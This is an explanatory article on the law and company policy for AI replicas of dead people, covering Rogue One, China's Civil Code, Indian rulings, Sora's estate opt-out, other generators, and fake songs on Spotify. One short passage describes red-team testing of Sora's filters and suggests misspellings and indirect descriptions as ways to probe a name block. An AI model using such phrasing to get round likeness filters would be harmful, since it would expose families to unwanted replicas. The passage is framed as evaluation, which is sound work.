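Britain has no general image right, so anyone who objects to a replica there has to find another legal basis. Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film, died in 1994. For *Rogue One* (2016), the film-makers had another actor play Tarkin and used visual effects to give him Cushing's face. Cushing's estate gave permission and received about £28,000.

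Tyburn Film Productions, a company run by Cushing's friend Kevin Francis, then claimed that the film-makers had also needed its permission. It relied on a 1993 agreement for a television project, which barred Cushing from letting anyone recreate him with special effects without Tyburn's consent. Tyburn sued Lucasfilm, the estate's executors, and Lunak, the Disney-owned company that produced the film.

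Since Lucasfilm and Lunak had not signed the agreement, Tyburn accused them of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained a benefit at Tyburn's expense and ought to return it. The claim fits the facts awkwardly, because the studio may have saved a licence fee, but that doesn't by itself show that it did so at Tyburn's expense.

The film companies asked the court to reject the claim without a trial and lost. In September 2024 Tom Mitcheson, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, dismissed their appeal. He thought it difficult to define the limits of a developing area of law before a court had examined the facts. He found only that Tyburn had an arguable case at that stage, and did not recognise a right in Cushing's face.

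Even a complete victory for Tyburn would do little for most families, because its claim depends on an unusual contract that an actor signed a year before he died. Tyburn was also challenging a replica that the actor's executors had agreed to. A family without such a contract would have to rely on something else, such as passing off or the copyright in old recordings. Performers' rights cover recordings of a performance, so they do not clearly help against a new performance in a cloned voice.

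The British government has raised the possibility of a personality right, which could change this, but ministers would have to decide whether the right survives death and for how long. The DSA does not apply in Britain either. The regulator Ofcom has applied Britain's own online safety law to some chatbots that imitate dead people, but that law targets particular kinds of harm and does not give heirs a veto.

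The table compares the main rules. The row for Denmark describes the draft that the government sent to the Commission.

| Country | Right | Who can act after death | Term after death | Platform's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (proposed) | Consent to realistic digital imitations; a separate right for performances | Heirs for performances; unclear for other imitations | 50 years | Act on valid notices; for performances, large sharing platforms must also try to prevent uploads |
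| Germany | Consent to images; commercial and dignity rights in personality | Close relatives for images and dignity; heirs for commercial use | 10 years for images and commercial use; longer for dignity | Act on notices that show a breach |
| France | Relatives' claim for their own injury | Relatives who can prove injury | No fixed term | Act on notices, but the injury may be hard to assess |
| Spain | Protection of honour, privacy and image | Person named in the will, then close relatives, then prosecutors | Relatives' lifetimes; 80 years for prosecutors | Act on notices that show an intrusion |
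| Italy | Consent to portraits | Spouse and children, then other relatives | No fixed term | Act on notices, subject to broad exceptions |
| United Kingdom | No general right | Depends on another claim, such as contract or passing off | Depends on the claim | No general duty to remove replicas of the dead |

### Data protection and disclosure

A voice recording is personal data while the speaker is alive, so a living person can often use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to object to a clone of their voice. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, but it lets member states make their own rules for dead people's data.

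Denmark applies the GDPR to a dead person's data for ten years after death. France lets people leave instructions about what happens to their data after they die. Spain and Italy let relatives and some others exercise certain rights on a dead person's behalf, though Italy lets people forbid this in writing for online services.

These rules could help a family before a replica exists. For example, a son might ask a company to delete recordings of his mother that it is using to build a chatbot. The rules are less useful once a stranger has published a clip, and a company may dispute whether its finished model still contains her personal data. British data protection law covers only living people.

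The EU's AI Act addresses deception by requiring generators to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic sound, images, video and text. It also requires people or organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* give 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the marking deadline for generators already on the market, but not delaying the duty to disclose deepfakes.

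The disclosure duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would probably not apply to a fan who posts a dead singer's cloned voice as a hobby. The Act also defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to "existing" persons, and a defendant could argue that this excludes the dead. A court would probably reject that argument, because a deepfake of a real person can deceive viewers whether or not the person is alive.

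The maker of an artistic or satirical work can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, perhaps in the credits. A film like *Rogue One* could therefore comply with a short notice, and the AI Act would not require the studio to ask the actor's family first.

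## Relatives' claims and platform duties in China and India

In China, close relatives can sue over an AI replica of a dead person, and in September 2026 the country's highest court told judges to support such claims. Relatives in India have much weaker legal grounds. In 2023 the Delhi High Court held that an actor's rights over his identity had ended when he died, although the same court regularly protects living celebrities from AI imitations.

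### The "revived" entertainers of 2024

In March 2024, a digital version of Tang Xiaoou, founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, gave a talk at the company's annual event three months after his death. Around the same time, video makers were posting clips in which digital versions of dead entertainers told fans they had never left. *The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) describes China as the place where this technology and its commercial use are most advanced.

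One clip imitated Qiao Renliang, a singer and actor who killed himself in 2016 after suffering from depression and online abuse. According to the South China Morning Post, its maker cloned his voice and made the imitation tell his fans and parents that he was "not really gone but retired to live a peaceful life". His father said nobody had asked the family, and compared the videos to rubbing salt on their wounds. Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI* reports that the videos of Qiao were taken down after his father objected, but that many similar videos stayed on a short-video platform. Clips of up to a minute sold for 80 to 600 yuan (about $11 to $83).

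The family of the singer Coco Lee, who died in 2023, also objected to the videos, saying in a statement quoted in Asia News Network's *AI ‘resurrection’ of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns* that they had disrupted the family's lives and harmed her mother, who was already grieving. Their lawyer asked fans to honour Lee by respecting her relatives. Many of these videos were probably meant as tributes, which makes them harder to challenge under a law that only forbids insults.

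In October 2025 a tea company published an AI-generated video in which Zhang Tianfu, a late tea expert, endorsed its products. His family threatened legal action and regulators scrutinized the video, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025).

### Who can sue under China's Civil Code

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents can sue. The only other relatives who can sue are siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, and they can do so only if there is no spouse or child and both parents are dead.

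Qiao's father could therefore sue at once. A cousin, friend or record company could never sue. If a widow commissions a chatbot of her husband and his brother objects, the brother has no claim while she is alive. Article 994 does not specify what happens when the widow agrees but her husband's mother objects.

The Code also provides that nobody can transfer or inherit personality rights. Relatives' right to sue comes from their relationship to the dead person, much as it does in Spain, so no company can build a portfolio of dead celebrities' rights as American companies do. The claim has no fixed term and lasts as long as someone on the list is alive. That could be 80 years if the person left young grandchildren, or no time at all if they left no family.

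Article 1018 of China's Civil Code defines a likeness as any external image by which people can identify a particular person. Article 1019 forbids others to make, use or publish a likeness without consent, and specifically mentions forgery using information technology. A claimant does not have to prove that the maker wanted profit or meant to insult. Article 1023 extends these rules to voices, as far as they fit. The Code has exceptions for news reporting, teaching and some other uses, but no express exception for satire.

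These articles are written for a living person who can give or refuse consent. 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, quotes what the Supreme People's Court said about deceased people on 7 September 2026. Courts should support a claim by close relatives under article 994 if someone uses AI to make or use a dead person's "virtual digital image" without authority and thereby infringes the person's name, likeness or reputation.

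The wording for the dead is a little narrower than the rule for the living. Generating and using a living person's recognisable image without consent infringes their rights. For the dead, the image must also lead to an infringement, so the maker of an affectionate tribute could argue that it caused none. That argument seems weak because the Code treats an unauthorised likeness as an infringement in itself, but a judge could accept it.

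Protection for dead people's voices is less certain, because the passage on the dead mentions images but not voices, while the passage on the living covers both. A family could point out that article 994's list is open-ended and that the Code treats voices as it does likenesses. The tea advertisement would be an easy case because it showed Zhang's face, but an audiobook in a dead actor's voice would be harder.

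The court's document has 24 articles and is less binding than a statute. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it is a policy document that guides judges in applying existing law, but it carries significant practical authority. The passage on the dead may have been added late. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026) infers from an official article that the court's judicial committee approved the draft in principle but told the drafters to address the rights of the dead.

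### The Beijing voice ruling

The leading Chinese decision on a cloned voice concerned a living woman. She had recorded audiobooks, and a company that held the recordings let another company use them to build a text-to-speech product. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in her favour. According to WIPO, two companies had to pay her a total of 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). A third had to apologise but owed her no money because it was not at fault.

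The ruling helps families because a Chinese record company that owns a dead singer's albums would probably not be able to license a clone of the voice on its own. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) explains that anyone who uses a voice in a recording, or lets others use it, needs permission from the person whose voice it is. Jason Isbell and his fellow musicians make a similar argument against Suno in the United States.

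The court also held that a voice is identifiable if the general public, or "the public within a certain scope", can recognise it from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. A dead teacher's pupils might count as such a public. The voice does not need commercial value, whereas California and New York require it and so exclude the teacher's children from bringing a claim.

Zhao notes that the 2026 guidance makes fault the normal condition for liability in AI cases. A family that wants compensation would usually have to show that the defendant knew, or should have known, it was doing wrong. A family that only wants the clone to stop may not need to show this, as the apology in the Beijing case suggests.

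### What Chinese platforms and AI companies must do

Under article 1195 of China's Civil Code, a relative can send a platform a complaint that includes their real identity and initial evidence. The platform must pass the complaint to the uploader and take suitable measures, such as removing the clip. If it delays, it shares liability for the additional harm. The uploader can reply with evidence that the clip is lawful. The platform must then restore it unless the relative sues or complains to the authorities within a reasonable time, whereas the American NO FAKES bill does not require hosts to restore clips.

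The 2026 guidance places similar duties on companies whose AI systems generate the content. *China Youth Daily*'s *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that an AI company is liable for the harm if it learns from a rights holder that its system is producing infringing content and does not promptly stop it. If a user deliberately prompted the system to produce that content, the company may also have to block the prompts. This is a much simpler basis for a claim than Tennessee's "primary purpose" test, because a family could ask the company behind a general video generator to stop it from imitating their son without proving that the tool existed for that purpose. The company could easily block his name, but it would have difficulty blocking every description of him.

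Courts can also issue an injunction against the user, the platform or the AI company before a full trial if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court's example was a living person whose face someone had put into a fabricated sexual rumour. The Code provides these injunctions for people whose own personality rights are under threat, so a platform might object that a grieving father does not qualify. But it would be odd for a court to support his claim and then make him wait months for a judgment while the clip spreads.

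Chinese regulators also impose duties that apply without a lawsuit. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, which took effect on 10 January 2023, use "deep synthesis" to mean generating or altering text, sound, images and virtual people. According to the law firm Han Kun's guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the provisions cover both the services and the companies that supply their technology, and services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities.

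Services that edit faces or voices in China must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The provisions do not specify who can consent for a dead person. China's data protection law, however, lets close relatives access, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive.

Since 1 September 2025, services that generate synthetic content have had to label it in a way people can see or hear, and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. They must mark a clip as possibly synthetic if they find only the uploader's declaration, and as suspected synthetic if they detect other traces of AI.

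### New rules on digital humans and companions

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed rules for "digital virtual humans". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* gives 6 May as the deadline for comments and notes a requirement for separate consent. CGTN (2026) reports that, under the draft, services should not infringe the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge. If the final text keeps that wording, a company might comply by telling the family, even if the family objects.

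Chen Bing (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, praises the draft rules for dividing responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the material. Platforms would have to review content continually and block violations, so families would not have to find every copy themselves. The rules were still a draft when he wrote in August.

A different set of rules, on AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026) lists a ban on offering minors "virtual relatives". A company therefore apparently cannot give a twelve-year-old a chatbot of her dead father, even if her mother requests it. For adults, the rules prohibit encouraging emotional dependence, but a mourner might become dependent without any encouragement. Services with at least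 a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment.

### Sushant Singh Rajput and Jayalalithaa

After the actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020, his father, Krishna Kishore Singh, sued to stop films based on his son's life, including *Nyay: The Justice*. In July 2023 Justice C. Hari Shankar of the Delhi High Court refused an injunction. He held that Rajput's rights of privacy, publicity and personality had died with him and that his father could not inherit them. The film also drew on public reports, so its makers did not need anyone's consent.

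The Madras High Court had taken a similar view in April 2021. J. Jayalalithaa, a film star who became chief minister of Tamil Nadu, died in 2016. Her niece, J. Deepa, tried to stop the film *Thalaivi* and the web series *Queen*. The court held that a person's privacy and reputation end at death and that heirs cannot inherit reputation the way they inherit land or goods. A year earlier the same court had recognised Deepa and her brother as Jayalalithaa's legal heirs. That status let them inherit her house but did not let them control who portrayed her.

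Both cases involved actors playing a dead person in a dramatised story, which California and New York would also allow without consent. The Delhi ruling did not depend on the kind of use, and if the right no longer exists, an advertiser cannot infringe it either. An Indian judge could still decide that a cloned voice in a soap advertisement is different, because it takes something of commercial value and contributes nothing to public debate. The ruling was also interim, and the Supreme Court could take another view.

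### Wide protection until death

Two months after the Rajput ruling, the same High Court protected the living actor Anil Kapoor from AI imitations. Gujarat Samachar's *Delhi HC steps up protection of personality rights* (2026) calls the decision a landmark. It says that Indian courts treat a person's identity as personal property linked to privacy and dignity under Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. This link to Article 21 makes the right strong while the person is alive and helps to explain why a judge would end it at death.

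The orders can bind hosting platforms as well as the person who made the replica. In January 2026 the court protected Akira Nandan, who was not an established celebrity but had a "noticeable presence" in entertainment. According to Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*, the order required the defendants, including hosting platforms, to take down deepfakes of him. SCC Online's *Delhi High Court protects Jubin Nautiyal’s personality rights* reports that the singer obtained an injunction covering AI-generated pictures, videos and merchandise before the other side had been heard.

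In March 2026 the court ruled in the actress Sonakshi Sinha's case against the chatbot company Character Technologies and others. Maheshwari & Co's *Delhi High Court Reinforces Celebrity Rights in AI Misuse* interprets the decision to mean that a technology platform cannot freely replicate someone's face, voice or persona. All these claimants were alive, so none of the orders tested the 2023 ruling. The difference between protection for the living and the dead is still hard to justify. A singer can have a clone taken down within days of asking, but if she dies the following week, her children may have no claim against the next clone.

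### Dead singers and politicians

S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, who died in September 2020, was one of India's best-known playback singers (singers who record the songs that actors mime in films). The makers of the 2023 Telugu film *Keedaa Cola* used AI to recreate his voice. His son, S. P. Charan, sent them a legal notice demanding an apology and compensation. He objected mainly to the lack of permission. Under the reasoning in the Rajput case, he would have struggled to show that the makers needed permission. He might have had a stronger claim based on the copyright in any recordings they had used.

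In early 2024, the composer A. R. Rahman used AI versions of two dead singers, Bamba Bakya and Shahul Hameed, for a song in the film *Lal Salaam*. He said he had obtained permission from their families and paid the families. Such payments may become normal in the film industry whatever the courts decide, because composers, unlike anonymous uploaders, have reputations to protect.

Indian political parties have used AI to recreate their own late leaders. In January 2024, a digital M. Karunanidhi, who led the DMK party and died in 2018, appeared at a book launch and praised the government of his son, M. K. Stalin. The next month, a rival party released a speech in the cloned voice of its late leader, Jayalalithaa, urging people to support its current leader. Neither of the dead leaders could have known about the politics of 2024. Stalin presumably did not object to his father's endorsement,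 and a right held by relatives would not stop a family from attributing statements that suit it to a dead relative.

### India's rules of February 2026

India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amended rules apply to synthetic sound, images and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Companies that offer tools for making such material must label it prominently and embed lasting information about its origin. Large social media services must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label it if it is. A service that knowingly lets violations through can lose its safe harbour.

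Removal times became much shorter:

- three hours, down from 36, after a court order or a notice from an authorised government officer
- two hours, down from 24, after a complaint about intimate images or electronic impersonation
- 36 hours, down from 72, for most other requests to remove prohibited material
- seven days, down from 15, for other complaints

An heir can use some of these rules, but would have difficulty using the fastest ones. A dead man's daughter could get the three-hour removal only by persuading an official or winning a court order, and the Rajput ruling is an obstacle to winning one. The two-hour rule applies to complaints from the individual shown or "any person on his behalf". The daughter could say that she is acting for her father, but the platform could reply that a dead person cannot appoint a representative.

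Her best option is probably an ordinary complaint to the platform. Any user can make one, and the list of prohibited material includes content that impersonates another person. She would not need to prove that she had inherited anything. If the platform refused, she could appeal to a government-appointed committee. However, the committee might not regard a labelled tribute as impersonation, since nobody would mistake it for the real man.

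### One complaint in two countries

In the earlier example of the dead teacher whose cloned voice insults her pupils, her son has a claim of his own in China under article 994. He has to show that he is her son, that people who knew her recognise the voice, and that the remarks are false and damage her reputation. The platform becomes liable if it ignores his complaint, and the AI company becomes liable if it keeps producing the clips.

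In India, a relative can complain to the platform and expect an answer within days, but has no clear civil claim. Criminal law may help, because defaming a dead person is an offence if the remark would have harmed them when alive and the speaker intends to hurt the family's feelings. A stranger who meant the impersonation as a joke could deny that intention.

Indian platforms face stricter deadlines than Chinese ones, since China's Civil Code requires only prompt action. These deadlines matter most to people who can get a court order, who in India are usually alive. The two countries differ most when a dead singer's clone appears in an inoffensive, clearly labelled soap advertisement. A Chinese family could probably stop the advertisement and ask for compensation, while an Indian family would probably have to rely on copyright or argue that consumers thought the singer's estate had approved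 the soap.

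## OpenAI's Sora and the opt-out for estates

An estate with no clear legal claim may still persuade a company to stop making replicas of the dead person. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, users needed a living person's permission to put them in a video but could freely depict many dead public figures. After families complained, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let other estates opt out. It closed the app the following April for unrelated reasons.

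### A consent rule for the living

People who wanted to appear in Sora videos first recorded themselves speaking and showing their face from several angles. OpenAI called the resulting likeness a "cameo". According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the cameo's owner decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see and delete every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts.

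In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the underlying model, OpenAI promised to block depictions of real people who had not given this kind of consent and to prevent users from generating public figures from a text description. Sora checked each prompt before making a video, then checked the finished frames and a transcript of the speech to catch forbidden requests that the first check had missed.

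The system card did not mention the dead. Its rule on public figures, read literally, would have covered King, but OpenAI allowed videos of "historical figures". Android Authority reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed this to PCMag. The launch rules on music also left out the dead, since they blocked only imitations of "living artists".

### From the first videos to the King statement

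Users soon made videos of King shoplifting and fleeing from the police, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) describes one clip of him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and another of him wrestling Malcolm X. Other videos were merely silly, such as Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy.

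On 7 October Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her videos of him, writing that "it's NOT what he'd want". That day, Bernice King said she felt the same way about her father. George Carlin's daughter, Kelly, was getting daily emails about new videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers were not showing the care they would want for their own families.

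In its first offer, on 8 October, OpenAI said representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likeness. It didn't tell Axios what "recently" meant. Williams had been dead for 11 years and King for 57. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* (2025) reported that Sora already seemed to be blocking several dead celebrities.

OpenAI and King, Inc., the company that manages King's estate, issued a joint statement late on 16 October. OpenAI paused all videos of King while it worked on "guardrails for historical figures". It also repeated its opt-out offer to other estates, this time omitting the words "recently deceased". Engadget noted that the wording suggested a suspension rather than a permanent ban.

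Four days later, OpenAI also tightened its rules for living performers after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and others. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company promised to answer complaints "expeditiously".

### What the opt-out required

The joint statement left it to estates to request an opt-out, but did not explain who counted as an authorised representative or what proof they needed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, found it unclear whether OpenAI would decide requests case by case. An anonymous agency executive quoted in The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* said there was no formal process and that attempts to opt out had been "slow and cumbersome".

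Some requests did work. Two weeks after the statement, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya reported in *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025) that it had stopped unauthorised uses on behalf of the families of well-known dead people. Families without a lawyer may have found it harder to stop such uses.

OpenAI's statement was also loosely worded. It let estates refuse the use of a likeness in "cameos", a feature that only a living person could set up. OpenAI presumably meant any depiction, since it had stopped all videos of King. The company said that families should ultimately have control, but it let estate owners and representatives make the requests, and they may not be family, as in Marilyn Monroe's case.

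Shi and DiFranzo suggest letting relatives who do not control the estate ask for a review or a correction, without giving every relative a veto. Under their proposal, Zelda Williams could have complained to OpenAI whether or not she controlled her father's publicity rights.

The pause applied to new videos, and the statement included no promise about existing ones. OpenAI had tools that could trace a clip back to Sora, which might have helped an estate prove where the clip came from. But OpenAI could not delete copies from TikTok or YouTube, so the estate had to complain to each host. Unlike the owner of a cameo, the estate had no list of the videos and had to search for them.

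### Who pays for protection

An opt-out leaves most of the work to the estate, which has to discover that a generator is imitating the dead person, show that it has authority to object, and repeat this for every other generator. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises OpenAI for making estates search the internet for misuse that the company could have prevented. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an opt-in for rights holders within days of the launch, according to Michigan Public, but the joint statement offered estates only an opt-out.

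An opt-in shifts the burden to the user, who has to find the estate and get permission, and to the generator, which has to recognise the people it may not show. This seems manageable for famous people, because Sora was already meant to block living public figures.

If a dead singer has no active estate, an opt-out does not protect him because nobody sends the request. An opt-in protects him automatically, but nobody can give permission, so a museum could not recreate him for an exhibition. The Guardian's *Legacies Condensed to AI Slop* (2025) mentions a Sora video of Karl Marx shopping. Marx died in 1883, and it would make little sense to look for the heirs of someone who died so long ago to ask for permission.

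An opt-in for the dead needs a cut-off date. OpenAI used the phrase "recently deceased" to limit who could object, but it could have provided a cut-off if the company had defined it and required consent for everyone it covered.

The joint statement also covered only public figures. For a private person, such as the dead teacher in the earlier examples, uploaded photographs posed a greater danger than prompts containing her name. OpenAI restricted uploads showing realistic people at launch, but its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented.

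The March rules did not provide for relatives to consent on a dead person's behalf. A son who wanted to animate an old photograph of his mother could truthfully attest to her consent only if she had agreed while alive. A stranger with the same photograph could falsely attest to the same thing. OpenAI did apply stricter filters to these videos, which may have prevented some of the worst ones.

### OpenAI's free-speech argument

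OpenAI defended its exemption for historical figures by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting them. Blocking depictions of a person can stop both critical and racist portrayals. The pause on depictions of King ruled out a respectful re-enactment for a history lesson as well as videos of him making monkey noises. California's replica law exempts satire and biographical films, so OpenAI's opt-out gave estates more control than the law did.

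Bernice King replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". This is a weak legal argument because American law protects much foolish speech, but OpenAI did not need a legal reason to refuse the videos. The law journal article *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* points out that the First Amendment restricts the government and probably leaves a company free to regulate what users make with its product.

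Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* expressed sympathy for King's family but also concern that politicians would demand similar blocks. It described a possible future in which half the image generators would mock only Democrats and the rest would not show real people at all.

The free-speech argument does not explain why OpenAI treated the living and the dead so differently. Satire about a serving president matters more to public debate than a clip of John F. Kennedy telling jokes, yet Sora's rules blocked only the satire. OpenAI could answer that a fake of a living politician does more damage, since it might swing an election. Legal caution seems at least as likely an explanation, because only the living can sue for defamation. According to The Guardian, some people thought OpenAI was using historical figures to test what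 the law would allow.

### Whether the blocks held

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Sora's blocks on dead people. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* cited a *Newsweek* report that users could still generate dead celebrities after the October changes. It mentioned videos of Elvis Presley, Tupac Shakur, Queen Elizabeth II and King. The King videos do not show that his block failed, since users may have made them before the pause. An opt-out would allow the others if their estates had not yet asked for a block.

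Before launch, OpenAI tested Sora's filters with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. It reported that the filters blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness. The published results also covered violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion, but had no category for showing someone without permission, so they don't measure how well Sora could keep Martin Luther King Jr. out of an otherwise harmless video. A useful test would have included misspellings of his name and descriptions such as "the preacher at the Lincoln Memorial in 1963".

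### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing the new rules on photographs, OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down. AP (2026) recalled the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other businesses could build into their products.

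The March rules did not include the opt-out or mention estates or the dead, and they still protected only "living artists" from musical imitation. An estate that had obtained a block from OpenAI had nothing to enforce against the next video generator.

OpenAI promised to permanently delete the data from people's use of Sora after giving them a chance to export their videos. The deletion would remove the originals but not the copies on other sites. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for harms that were still "reverberating".

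### Rules at Google, xAI and Meta

Google Cloud tells developers that the business version of Google's video generator, Veo, rejects requests for a realistic image of a "prominent person" unless Google has put the project on an approved list. The rule doesn't distinguish between the living and the dead, so an estate probably doesn't have to ask for a block. A studio that has the estate's permission still needs Google's approval.

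Google's complaint procedure is much less suitable for the dead. Google lets people report images and videos made with its Gemini app that imitate them, but they must take a selfie and pass a check that they are alive and are the person shown. A widow cannot do this for her husband. She can use Google's general form for illegal content, but many countries have no law that makes such a video illegal.

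xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has an *Acceptable Use Policy* that bans deceptive impersonation of "a real person" and pornographic depictions of people. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, gives its date as 14 August 2026. The policy also bans violating anyone's right of publicity. These clauses do not mention death, but "a real person" could reasonably include a dead one. The publicity clause is less help, since many dead people have no such right.

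Meta briefly tried an opt-out for living people. Its Muse Image generator, launched on 7 July 2026, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out to prevent it. Account holders who had died could not have opted out, and without a notification their families might never have known. Meta withdrew the feature after three days of criticism from users and organisations including SAG-AFTRA, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). OpenAI had taken 16 days to pause videos of King, and it kept the opt-out for other deceased people.

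### Dead actors' voices for sale

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs uses an opt-in for famous voices. According to CMG Worldwide (2024), ElevenLabs announced in July 2024 that it had licensed the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier from their estates, so that its app could read books and articles aloud in clones of those voices.

ElevenLabs now also runs a marketplace where businesses can request a voice for advertisements, films or games. Its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* lists more than twenty dead people, including John Wayne, Maya Angelou and the physicist Richard Feynman. A customer describes the project and its intended audience, and the rights holder decides whether to approve it. The two sides then agree on terms such as where and for how long the customer can use the voice. This can take several weeks. The toy company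 Hasbro licenses the voices of Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head through the same procedure.

An estate that reviews each project can refuse an advertisement it finds tasteless, which is more control than Sora's all-or-nothing block offered. Project review may also give estates power that the law no longer gives them. Thomas Edison is on the list, although he died in 1931 and California's 70-year right would have ended decades ago. ElevenLabs tells customers that using a celebrity's voice requires permission from "the person or their estate", without mentioning that such rights can expire.

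An estate's approval also doesn't show what the dead person would have wanted. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *ElevenLabs’ Latest Release Highlights the Issue of Digital Necromancy*, objected to the lack of consent and to the risk that listeners would think the actors had actually said the words. Garland died in 1969 and could hardly have anticipated a machine reading new books in her voice.

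ElevenLabs is stricter with ordinary customers than with rights holders such as John Wayne's, who can license his voice for an advertisement. According to ConductAtlas' *Celebrity Voice Cloning Blocked*, ElevenLabs promises in its safety policy to block clones of celebrities and other "high risk voices", though the quoted passage does not specify whether that includes dead celebrities. For the company's most realistic clones, its *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* limits customers to their own voice, even if another person consents. A widow therefore could not make one from her husband's recordings, even if he had left her written permission.

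## Songs and videos in the names of dead artists on Spotify, Deezer and YouTube

In July 2025 a new song called "Together" appeared on the official Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989. His record label had not approved it. Whoever made the song had apparently used AI. They had made little effort to sound like Foley, but his name was enough to put the song in front of his listeners.

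### How the song reached Foley's page

404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* describes a slow country song with a male singer, piano and electric guitar. The picture beside it showed a man who looked nothing like Blaze Foley. Craig McDonald, whose label Lost Art Records releases Foley's recordings and manages his Spotify page, said any fan would know at once that the song was not Foley's. According to MusicRadar's *I can clearly tell you that this song is not Blaze*, he worried that newcomers might take it for Foley's work.

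The song came through SoundOn, a distributor owned by TikTok. RNZ's *How an AI-generated song ended up on a dead artist's Spotify page* describes the likely route. Someone claimed to be Foley and asked SoundOn to send the song to other services. SoundOn delivered it under Foley's name, it appeared on his Spotify page, and the royalties went to the uploader.

SoundOn could have asked for proof that the customer represented Foley, and a quick search would have shown that he had been dead for 36 years. Spotify knew that Lost Art managed Foley's page but gave it no chance to approve the song before it appeared there. Content matching would not have caught the song because it was new, and even software that recognised Foley's voice would probably have missed it.

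McDonald's wife noticed the song one weekend, and the label contacted its own distributor, Secretly Distribution, according to ITC.ua's *AI-generated songs of deceased artists appeared on Spotify*. According to The Fader's 22 July report, *Spotify responds after AI-generated song appears on late country singer’s profile* (2025), the song appeared the week before. Spotify removed it for breaking its rules on deceptive content. TikTok said it had taken down the song and the uploader's account, according to *Spotify is reportedly publishing AI tracks from dead musicians*.

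Fake songs also appeared on the pages of other dead musicians. One called "Happened To You" was on the page of Guy Clark, a country singer who died in 2016, and had the same copyright mark, "Syntax Error", as "Together". Michigan Public (2025) reported another on the page of Sophie, an electronic musician who died in 2021. This happens to living musicians too. Someone uploaded an AI song to the page of Uncle Tupelo, the former band of Wilco's Jeff Tweedy.

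McDonald thought the responsibility was "all on Spotify". A check would do the most good there, because an uploader refused by one distributor can try another, while a check on the artist's page would apply to songs from all of them. But SoundOn seems to share the responsibility, since it was the only company that dealt directly with the uploader.

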